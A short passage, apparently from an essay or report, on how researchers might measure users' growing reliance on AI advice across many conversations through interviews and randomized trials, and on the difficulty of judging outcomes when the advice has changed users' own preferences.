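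Growing reliance is also hard to see in one conversation, because it builds up over many. Sharma and colleagues recommend studying users across several conversations, interviewing them and running randomized trials. A trial that gave otherwise similar users different advice could show how far the advice changes what they do. Interviews a year later could help show whether the advice left them better off. But if it had also changed what they wanted, the interviewers would have to decide whether to judge the results by the old preferences or the new ones.
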